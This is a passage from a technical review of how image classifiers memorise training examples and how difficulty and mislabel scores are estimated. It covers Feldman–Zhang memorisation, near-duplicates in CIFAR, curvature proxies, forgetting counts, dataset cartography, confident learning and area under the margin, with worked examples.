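| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

CIFAR-100 has 5 million same-class pairs, so a few would pass a low threshold by chance. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 after running the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks per run. The runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

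Most of the affected test pictures depend on a single training picture, which corresponds to a useful singleton in Feldman's theory.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the training pictures in CIFAR-100's pairs, which number at most 1,015, or 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test pictures, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point total loss. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test pictures barely changed, so memorising these training pictures helped almost only the test pictures paired with them.

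Feldman and Zhang did not repeat this on ImageNet, where strong pairs can explain less of the lost accuracy. More than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. Even if all of those were 0.4, the rest were 1, and the effects added up, the 1,641 pairs would account for about 1.7 points of accuracy, half of the 3.4 lost in the removal experiment. The remainder would have to come from many weaker influences, which fit less well with the idea that a rare example helps its own small group.

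### Near-duplicates

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. They occur because the datasets' creators collected images in bulk and then split them into training and test sets. Memorising such a picture raises test accuracy but would help much less on new photographs.

Barz (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images and 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set. Barz replaced those test images with new ones to make the ciFAIR test sets and reports that accuracy dropped by 9% to 14% relative to the original. This presumably refers to a relative rise in errors, since replacing 3.3% of a test set cannot lower accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

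If a fifth of the 1,015 pairs are duplicates with influences between 0.4 and 1, they account for between 0.8 and 2 points of the 2.54-point loss on CIFAR-100. Even the lower estimate is nearly a third of the total. The pairs with lower influence are mostly similar pictures from different sets, which are the kind of evidence required to support the theory, but they support it less strongly than the full 2.54-point loss suggests.

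Becker and colleagues also found that their penalty on memorisation lowered test accuracy less on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100, although training accuracy and the ability to predict random labels were similar on both. So part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100 comes from having seen the test pictures before.

Duplicates within the training set cause a different problem, because they make the estimator understate memorisation. Suppose the penguin photo has a duplicate with the same label, and training on either one is enough to classify the photo correctly 95% of the time. Of the networks that did not train on the photo, 70% trained on its duplicate and get it right 95% of the time, while the other 30% get it right 20% of the time. Accuracy without the photo is then 72.5% instead of 20%, and the score drops from 0.75 to about 0.23, just under the threshold. Removing both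 photos would still reduce accuracy to 20%.

### Why retraining the last layer is not enough

Training 4,000 networks from scratch still takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, saved the output of its second-to-last layer for every picture, and then trained only a new last layer on each of 4,000 random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 pictures with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full training. It also produced 457 high-influence pairs, but the pictures in most of them did not look alike.

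The earlier layers had already trained on every picture, including those left out of a given subset. They represent a memorised picture similarly to others with the same label, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without having trained on it. The left-out pictures also influenced test accuracy through the earlier layers. New last layers trained on 70% of the data reached 75.8%, practically the same as the 75.9% of the network trained on everything. Most of the memorisation therefore happens before the last layer, which agrees with the retraining experiments of Maini and colleagues.

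### Larger networks and more classes

A memorisation score depends on the image, the training set and the training method. Feldman and Zhang compared a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18, an Inception network and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and found that the sets of memorised images overlapped strongly. The estimates differed more between networks whose accuracies differed more.

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) studied how memorisation varies with network size, using 400 random subsets per setting. For CIFAR-100 they trained seven ResNets with between 8 and 110 layers. The average memorisation score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. The score is a network's accuracy on pictures it was trained on minus its accuracy on the same pictures when they are left out of training. Suppose a tiny network gets 70% right when it has seen the pictures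 and 50% when it hasn't, for an average score of 0.20. A medium one might reach 99% and 65%, for a score of 0.34. Beyond that size, accuracy on seen pictures can barely rise, but accuracy on unseen ones still can, so a larger network with 100% and 70% would score 0.30.

None of the MobileNets tested on ImageNet fitted the whole training set, and their average memorisation score kept rising with model size. So whether larger networks memorise more has no single answer, even under one definition of memorisation.

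The averages also hide a split. As networks grow, more pictures have scores near 0 and more have scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues followed each CIFAR-100 picture across the seven sizes and sorted the patterns, ignoring changes smaller than a chosen tolerance:

| Score as the network gets deeper | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays about the same | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
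| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

They write that larger networks memorise most pictures less than smaller ones do. The table does not really support this. Falling scores are the least common of the four named patterns, and even with scores that rise and then fall included, the two patterns together make up less than half. The shares also depend heavily on the tolerance. With 400 subsets, only about 120 networks have not seen a given picture. If half of these get it right, the standard error of that share is about 0.046, so some of the movement at a tolerance of 0.05 must be noise.

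Lukasik and colleagues inspected pictures with rising scores and found that many suit several labels or have a wrong one, such as a "sunflower" picture that also shows a bee. A plausible explanation is that a better network, trained without this picture, becomes surer that it shows a bee, while the same network trained with it still learns to answer "sunflower". The gap between the two accuracies widens and the score approaches 1. For a hard picture with a correct label, a better network is more likely to work out the answer from other pictures, so the score falls. This could help separate hard examples from mislabelled ones, but it requires training 2,800 networks, and the evidence is the researchers' own judgement of a sample of pictures.

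Knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to match the outputs of a larger one, gives some support to this reading. Lukasik and colleagues found that it lowered memorisation and raised test accuracy. With a 110-layer teacher and a 32-layer student, pictures with rising scores made up 97.2% of those that the student memorised less, but only 17.5% of the dataset. Distillation seems to keep the small network from fitting ambiguous or wrong labels, so its success does not contradict Feldman's argument for memorising rare, correctly labelled pictures.

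Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, trained ResNet-18s on the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and found that the memorisation scores of pictures from the first 10 classes rose with the number of classes. Tiny ImageNet showed a very similar trend. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, smaller training sets also gave higher scores, but this effect was weaker than that of adding classes.

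Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network of fixed size must learn more general features as the number of classes grows, and so must memorise more of the pictures those features do not cover. A simpler possibility is that some of the added classes look like the existing ones. In the usual alphabetical order, the first ten CIFAR-100 classes include "baby" and "beaver" but not "boy", "girl" or "otter". Adding those classes makes a blurry baby or beaver much harder to identify if the network was not trained on that picture, so its memorisation score would rise even if the network's features stayed just as good.

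They also tracked these pictures while a network learned ten classes at a time. When it could keep only 500 old pictures for review, its accuracy on high-scoring pictures dropped sharply after two more groups of classes. When it could review all the old pictures, its accuracy on the high-scoring ones stayed high. This is consistent with the network needing to keep training on those pictures to get them right.

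### Curvature as a cheap substitute

Even with subsampling, a full set of ImageNet scores takes 2,000 training runs of about 50 hours each. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed a substitute that needs one. They treat the loss on a picture as a function of its pixels and measure how sharply that function bends around the picture:

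$$\text{Curv}(x) \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hv_i)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is how the loss changes with each pixel, $h$ is a small step and each $v_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The method shifts the image slightly along each of a few random patterns and measures how much the gradient changes. Garg and colleagues average the result over all training epochs.

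A typical picture of an airplane is surrounded by similar pictures with the same label, so the loss is low all around it and the curvature is small. If the network has had to learn one picture as an exception, the loss should rise quickly when its pixels change, making the curvature large.

To check this, Garg and colleagues compared curvature from a single ResNet-18 with Feldman and Zhang's published scores, using cosine similarity:

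| Dataset | Weight decay | All training pictures | Pictures with the highest memorisation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | yes | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | no | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The last column covers the top 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-100 and the top 50,000 for ImageNet. Unlike a correlation, cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers that do not vary much. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Many real memorisation scores are near zero, which lowers that baseline, but the top-scored pictures all have similar scores, which raises it. The agreement is real but probably weaker than "0.90" suggests.

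Curvature and Feldman and Zhang's scores disagree partly because curvature picks out duplicate images with conflicting labels, which the scores miss. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, and 45 of the top 100 on ImageNet, belonged to such pairs. One CIFAR-100 image, for example, appears as both "girl" and "baby". To fit both labels, a network has to change its answer between two nearly identical images, which requires extremely high curvature. Garg and colleagues attribute the scores' failure to detect these pairs to incomplete fitting in the thousands of runs used to compute them, and to the way random subsets split up duplicates. When both copies are in the subset, a network that cannot fit both gets at least one wrong, and that image's score falls.

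They also mislabelled 1% to 10% of the training set using symmetric noise. Ranking examples by curvature detected the wrong labels with an AUC of nearly 1 on MNIST. As the noise increased, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.84 on CIFAR-100. However, symmetric noise is an easier test than human labelling errors.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason. They prove that

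$$|\text{mem}| \le \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Curv}] + c$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $c$ is the same for every picture. The proof assumes, among other things, that removing one example barely changes the average loss. The result looks like a straight-line relationship, but $c$ is a problem. One of its terms is about four times the number of training examples, multiplied by the gap between training and test loss and divided by $L_{\max}$. With 50,000 examples, that term is below 1 only if the gap is less than 1/200,000 of the largest loss. Since a memorisation score can never exceed 1 anyway, the theorem does not limit anything for a realistic network.

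The experimental evidence is better. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks and 100 of their ImageNet ones. They sorted the pictures into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted each bin's average score against its highest curvature. The points lay close to a line except at the two ends, especially on ImageNet. They fixed the fit at the ends by correcting for the number of pictures in each bin. But a plot of bins does not show how far individual pictures stray from the line, and averaging over 100 or 1,000 networks loses the saving in compute that makes curvature attractive.

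The paper also bounds the memorisation score under differentially private training. The privacy setting $\epsilon$ guarantees that including a picture in the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The probability of predicting the picture's label without training on it is therefore at least $e^{-\epsilon}$ times the probability with it, so its memorisation score is at most $1-e^{-\epsilon}$. This limit is 0.63 for $\epsilon = 1$ but 0.99995 for $\epsilon = 10$, which is almost no restriction because the score cannot exceed 1. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 private ResNet-18s and re-estimated the scores of CIFAR-100's 500 most memorised pictures. The average scores rose with $\epsilon$ but stayed well below the limit.

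Later substitutes need even less computation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up each picture's loss over training, which any training run computes anyway. They estimate that this takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the original scores. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026) instead adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, because networks tend to learn the less memorised pictures earlier.

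A substitute can correlate well with the memorisation score and still behave differently. Lukasik and colleagues checked two that earlier work had found to correlate with the memorisation score or the closely related consistency score: the average probability of the given label during training, and the layer at which a network settles on its answer. Neither had the memorisation score's two peaks near 0 and 1, and the average probability did not reproduce how memorisation of some pictures changes as networks grow.

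## Scoring how difficult each example is

Estimating memorisation scores takes thousands of training runs, but most difficulty scores need only one. These condense the network's predictions for each training image, recorded throughout training, into one or two numbers.

### Three pictures over six epochs

The table covers three invented training pictures, all labelled "lobster": a typical lobster, a lobster against a cluttered background, and a crab. It gives the probability of "lobster" after each epoch, with a tick where the network predicted "lobster".

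| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lobster | 0.7 ✓ | 0.9 ✓ | 0.9 ✓ | 0.9 ✓ | 1.0 ✓ | 1.0 ✓ |
| Cluttered lobster | 0.1 | 0.6 ✓ | 0.3 | 0.6 ✓ | 0.6 ✓ | 0.8 ✓ |
| Crab | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 ✓ |

Four scores follow from these rows:

| Picture | Learning time | Forgetting count | Mean confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lobster | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
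| Cluttered lobster | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Crab | 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The network gets the cluttered lobster right at epoch 2, wrong at epoch 3 and right from epoch 4 onwards, so its learning time is 4. A forgetting event is a change from a correct prediction to a wrong one, which happens once for this picture, between epochs 2 and 3. Its mean confidence is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.50. Variability is the standard deviation of the same six numbers. Their squared distances from 0.50 add up to 0.32, so the variability is √(0.32 / 6) = 0.23.

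The crab is the hardest picture by both learning time and mean confidence. Its forgetting count makes it look as easy as the typical lobster, because the network fits its label only at the last epoch and training ends before the network can forget it.

### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and checked the prediction for each picture whenever it came up in a batch. The forgetting count of picture $i$ is

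$$F_i = \sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ correct at check } t-1 \text{ and wrong at check } t\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A high count means that the network keeps losing the label after learning it. The score costs one training run and one stored counter per picture. The ranking after 75 epochs was already close to the final one, and 25 epochs gave a reasonable approximation.

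Toneva and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the pictures. In all five runs, the network learned and never forgot the same 15,628 pictures, 31.3% of the training set. These pictures tend to be plain, such as an airplane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones have unusual features. On MNIST, the share of never-forgotten pictures was 91.7%.

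Toneva and colleagues then removed pictures from CIFAR-10, starting with the never-forgotten ones, and retrained from scratch. Removing 30% of the training set left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 points. Removing pictures at random lowered it quickly. The forgotten pictures seem to contain most of what the network needs to classify the others. When they trained a network on 5,000 never-forgotten pictures and then on 5,000 forgettable ones, its accuracy on the never-forgotten pictures hardly fell. When they reversed the order, its accuracy on the forgettable pictures fell much more.

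Removing a block of 5,000 pictures hurt test accuracy more when the network had forgotten those pictures more often, except among the most forgotten pictures, where the harm shrank again. Toneva and colleagues suspect that outliers and wrong labels are the reason. When they changed 20% of the labels at random, the mislabelled pictures were among the most forgotten, and none was in the never-forgotten group. Over 200 epochs, the network had time to learn a wrong label and forget it repeatedly.

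Pictures that the network never learns need a special rule, because a plain forgetting count gives them zero. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026), which uses forgetting counts to order training examples for image segmentation, warns about this case. Toneva and colleagues rank these pictures as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often, and *Data Pruning* (2026) describes the same convention. If the run in the example had stopped at epoch 5, the crab would have had the lowest possible count or the highest, depending on the convention.

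### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, proposed plotting every training example on a map with two coordinates. Confidence is the average probability $p_e$ of the given label over the $E$ epochs, and variability is its standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

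Confidence and variability can both be measured in a single training run. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy to learn. They call examples with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability "ambiguous", meaning ambiguous to the network.

High variability is different from disagreement between people. "Dataset Cartography" used text data, including SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. Part of SNLI has labels from five people per pair. The five agreed less on pairs where the network's confidence was lower, and variability added little information about their agreement once confidence was known. Examples on which people disagree are therefore found mainly in the low-confidence part of the map, along with wrong labels.

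Dataset Cartography tested how wrong labels affect confidence by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and retraining the network. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test, but the test was easy because only easy examples had been flipped. When the classifier was run on the original labels, hand checks of samples found that 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

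### The consistency score

The consistency score measures how well a network predicts a picture's label from the rest of the data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define it as

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, $f$ is a network trained on it without the picture $x$, and the average is over values of $n$ from 10% to 90% of the full set. A high score means the picture is easy. A typical truck has a high score because even a small training set contains trucks like it. Accuracy on some low-scoring pictures falls as the training set grows and can end up below chance, because the additional data make the network more confident in a different class.

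At a fixed training set size, a picture's consistency is how accurately networks trained without it classify it. Feldman and Zhang calculate their memorisation score by subtracting this accuracy from the accuracy of networks trained with the picture. If networks nearly always fit a picture they train on, its memorisation score is therefore about one minus its consistency at that size.

For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine sizes, 18,000 in all, and used each network to score all the pictures it had not seen. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 ResNet-50s on 70% of the data. The best substitute they found that needs only one run was the probability of the given label averaged from the start of training, which is the confidence coordinate of the map above. Its rank correlation with the consistency score reached about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order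 and 0 no relation. This is useful because confidence is measured on pictures the network is training on but can approximate a score for pictures it has not seen. Scores based on the distance between pictures' pixels reached 0.15 at most.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how far into a trained network a prediction settles. At the input and after each layer, they compare the output for a picture with the outputs for all training pictures and take the most common label among the 30 closest. The prediction depth is the first layer where this label matches the network's final prediction at that layer and every later one. For example, if the network predicts "lobster" and the labels at the input and after the next five layers are crab, lobster, crab, lobster, lobster, lobster, the depth is 3, counting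 the input as layer 0.

Computing the score requires one trained network and many comparisons. Pictures with a low depth tend to be easy. Networks learn them earlier, classify them more accurately and make more consistent predictions about them when trained on different random subsets.

A picture can have one depth when the network trained on it and another when it did not. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-18s on random 90% subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure both, and described four extreme cases:

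| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Description | CIFAR-10 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

For the 100 pictures closest to the ostrich case, the vote after layer 4 was right 98% of the time when the networks had not trained on them, compared with 25% for the full network. The early vote would not help with new pictures, because finding such cases requires training on them with their labels.

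### Variance of gradients

The curvature score of Garg and colleagues measures how the gradient changes as a picture's pixels change. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, instead keep the picture fixed and measure how the gradient changes over training:

$$\text{VoG}(x) \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big(S_{t,j}-\mu_j\big)^2$$

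$S_{t,j}$ is how much the logit of the given label changes with pixel $j$ in the $t$-th saved copy of the network, $\mu_j$ is its average over the $K$ copies, and $N$ is the number of pixels. The method then compares each picture's score with the average for its class. It requires one training run plus a gradient calculation per picture and saved copy, and three copies give a stable ranking.

The meaning of a high score depends on when those copies of the network were saved. If they come from the last three epochs, high-scoring test pictures have the highest error rates, and many show cluttered backgrounds or extreme close-ups. If they come from the first three epochs, high-scoring pictures have lower error rates than low-scoring ones, because easy pictures cause most of the early changes to the network.

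### Use in 2025 and 2026

All five scores date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers now use them mostly as parts of other methods or as baselines. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) uses forgetting counts as a baseline for choosing a small training set. In its ImageNet example, it gathers them over ten epochs and stores about 5 megabytes. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) applies learning time to language models trained on human preferences, and finds that models of 2 to 9 billion weights learn examples in a consistent order over ten runs. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages learning speed, forgetting counts, variance of gradients, prediction depth and other scores into a single hardness value.

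Researchers also compare label-free methods against these scores. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) compared one of its label-free measures with forgetting counts and two other difficulty scores. Hard images scored high on this measure in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and low in PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs, while in CIFAR-10 the relation was weak or absent. The paper omitted the comparison for one further task because the difficulty scores disagreed with each other.

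### Does difficulty belong to the example or the network?

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same small network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 40 times and computed a range of difficulty scores in each run. The scores of hard pictures generally varied more between runs than those of easy ones. Averaging over a few runs left a lot of noise. Between two five-run averages, the median picture moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000, depending on the score, and some pictures moved much further. Even when the scores were used only to split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the pictures changed halves.

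Kwok and colleagues do not give a number of runs that is always enough. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so using 20 runs instead of five should roughly halve these shifts. Five runs are probably enough to compare large groups of easy and hard pictures, but too few to decide whether a particular picture is among the hardest 1%.

Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of two single runs, which seems more reassuring but is compatible with the previous result. Nearly a third of CIFAR-10 has a count of zero in every run, and the difference between those images and the often forgotten ones can keep the correlation high even if images with similar counts change order between runs.

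Most of the scores measure much the same thing. Kwok and colleagues compared ten, including the size of the gradient (GraNd) and of the prediction error (EL2N) early in training, and found that one shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation. Ranking examples by that component was no more stable than ranking them by a typical single score. Combining many scores from the same run, as *Anatomy of a failure* does, may therefore reduce the noise less than expected, and using more runs should help more.

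A picture's difficulty score also depends on the network's design. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNets and VGGs, an older family of convolutional networks, in several widths and depths. For many pictures, the average score differed between two designs by more than the run-to-run noise. They then trained a simple classifier to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 using the scores of the eight pictures most sensitive to design. With most of the difficulty scores, it identified the network correctly in all 20 runs that it had not trained on. The classifier did less well with eight random pictures, and no better than guessing with the eight least sensitive ones.

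The two designs may still rank the whole dataset similarly. Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between consistency scores from an Inception network and those from a ResNet-18 and two VGGs, though those scores are averages over many networks and all the designs are convolutional. Prediction depths also agreed better between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 than between the VGG-16 and a fully connected network.

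The gap is larger between a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, DeiT-Small, on retinal scans after both had been pretrained on ImageNet. They then calculated a decay rate for how readily each network forgot each scan. The rank correlations of these rates between two runs of the same design were 0.45 and 0.59, one for each design, while the correlation between the two designs was 0.30. If both designs ranked the scans identically apart from noise, the correlation between them would be about $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.59} = 0.52$, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. The results had the same order on photographs of 200 bird species.

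Difficulty depends on the picture, the network and, as Kozal and colleagues found when they added classes, the rest of the training set. A plain airplane will be easy for almost any image classifier, but a ranking of the hard pictures from one run of one network depends a good deal on that network.

### Different causes, similar scores

Jiang and colleagues inspected the CIFAR images with the lowest consistency scores. Some appeared to be mislabelled, some were ambiguous, and others were correctly labelled but showed unusual forms of their class, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle.

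They also removed the lowest-scoring pictures from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Test accuracy rose at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000. Mislabelled pictures were mostly at the bottom of the ranking, and rare but correctly labelled ones were just above them, with no clear boundary between the two. On CIFAR-10, which has few wrong labels, removing the lowest-scoring pictures was no better than removing random ones.

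Such scores do much better on symmetric noise, which mostly affects typical pictures. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a random 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and could identify more than 95% of those pictures using either mean confidence or mean accuracy during training.

Variance of gradients is weaker at detecting mislabelled examples, even when the errors are random. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of CIFAR-10's labels and found an average score of 0.85 for pictures with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level, but with 50,000 pictures even a small difference would be. The standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, the AUC would be only about 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.63 for CIFAR-100.

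Prediction depth uses more information, since it compares a picture's depth when the network has trained on it with its depth when it has not. It still groups mislabelled pictures with correctly labelled ones that look like another class, such as birds that resemble airplanes. The group with high depth in both cases contains damaged pictures as well as rare kinds.

Seedat and colleagues tested 13 scoring methods on eight artificially created kinds of hardness, mostly with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Random wrong labels and images from an unrelated dataset were much easier to detect than image-dependent wrong labels and atypical views, such as an object shifted partly out of the frame. The researchers knew which kind of hardness they had created in each test, but nobody knows this in advance for a real dataset, and they caution that the scores cannot be used to find out.

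## Detecting wrong labels automatically

A difficulty score ranks training images, but anyone cleaning a dataset also has to decide where in the ranking to set the cut-off. Confident learning (2019) and area under the margin (2020) each include a rule for setting it, and researchers still compare new detectors with them.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many pictures of each class have the label of each other class, then pick out those pictures. The method needs the given labels and, for every picture, class probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it. Northcutt and colleagues get these probabilities by cross-validation. They split the training set into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has predictions.

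A classifier that never saw a label cannot have memorised it, so a low probability for that label is evidence against it. How low is suspicious depends on the class, because networks are more confident about some classes than others. Confident learning therefore gives each class $j$ its own threshold, the average probability of $j$ over the set $X_j$ of pictures labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

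Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures labelled "cat" and 100 labelled "dog", and the classifier leans towards "dog".

| Given label | Pictures | What they show | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60 | clear cats | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cat | 20 | hard cats | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| cat | 20 | dogs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 80 | clear dogs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 10 | hard dogs | 0.4 | 0.6 |
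| dog | 10 | cats | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The threshold for "cat" is (60 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.52, and the same calculation for "dog" gives 0.81. The method counts each picture under the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If a picture reaches several thresholds, the method picks the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out. The clear cats reach 0.52 and count as cats, and the dogs labelled "cat" reach 0.81 and count as dogs. The method leaves out the hard cats and hard dogs, which reach neither threshold.

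| | Counted as cat | Counted as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled "dog" | 10 | 80 |

Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint. A simpler rule that assigns each image to its most probable class would have counted the 20 hard cats as dogs too.

To estimate noise rates, the method scales up each row so that it sums to the number of pictures with that label, which gives 75 and 25 for "cat" and about 11 and 89 for "dog". Dividing by 200 gives the estimated joint table of given and true labels, in which 18% of pictures have a wrong label, compared with 15% in reality. The estimate is too high because scaling treats the left-out pictures as if they had the same error rate as the counted ones, but in this example all the left-out pictures have correct labels.

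The simplest way to prune is to remove the 30 pictures in the off-diagonal cells. A variant uses the estimated table to find the number of errors in each class and removes that many pictures, starting with those that have the lowest probability for their given label. For "cat" the estimate is 25, so it would remove the 20 dogs and five hard cats. Another variant works cell by cell and removes the pictures with the largest gap in probability between the suspected class and the given one. The final classifier trains on the remaining pictures, with weights (here 1.15 for cats and 1.28 for dogs) that make up for the pictures removed from each true class.

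Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table finds every wrong label and no others if errors in the predicted probabilities never move a picture across a threshold. In the example, the classifier could give the mislabelled dogs any probability above 0.81 without changing the counts. But if it had given the hard cats 0.85 for "dog", the table would have flagged them too. The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the picture. Wei and colleagues showed with CIFAR-10N that human labels break this assumption.

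The estimated table can also reveal classes that overlap by design. On ImageNet, it suggested that 645 pictures of missiles are labelled as the broader class "projectile". The flags on individual pictures are less reliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to audit ten test sets. On ImageNet, human checkers found fault with only about 54% of the labels it flagged, including labels that were correct but not the only correct one. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match the ones people recognise. This is not surprising, because under 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so even a good detector will mostly flag hard pictures.

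### Area under the margin

Cross-validation means training several networks. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, instead use what happens during an ordinary training run. At each epoch $t$ they record the logit margin, which is the logit of the given label $y$ minus the highest logit of any other class, and then average it over the $T$ epochs:

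$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

A picture of a bird labelled "dog" keeps a negative margin for as long as the gradients from correctly labelled birds outweigh the gradient from its own wrong label. Averaging the margin over epochs matters because its value at a single epoch is very noisy. The margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled picture can cross several times during training, but their running averages separate after the first few epochs.

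Zero is a poor cut-off. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures have a negative average margin. Pleiss and colleagues find a better one by adding wrong labels of their own:

1. Choose a random share $1/(c+1)$ of the training pictures, where $c$ is the number of classes, and give them the label of an extra class that does not exist. For CIFAR-10 this is about 4,500 pictures.
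2. Train a network with $c+1$ outputs until the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run, and record every picture's average margin.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the average margins in the extra class.
4. Flag every other picture whose average margin is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with different pictures in the extra class, to check the ones used the first time.

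The pictures in the extra class have nothing in common, so the network can fit their label only by memorising them, as it would with random wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues use an extra class instead of an existing one because a random existing label might be the correct one for a picture that was already mislabelled. The two half-length runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run.

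They then removed the flagged pictures and retrained. WebVision50 below is the first 50 classes of WebVision.

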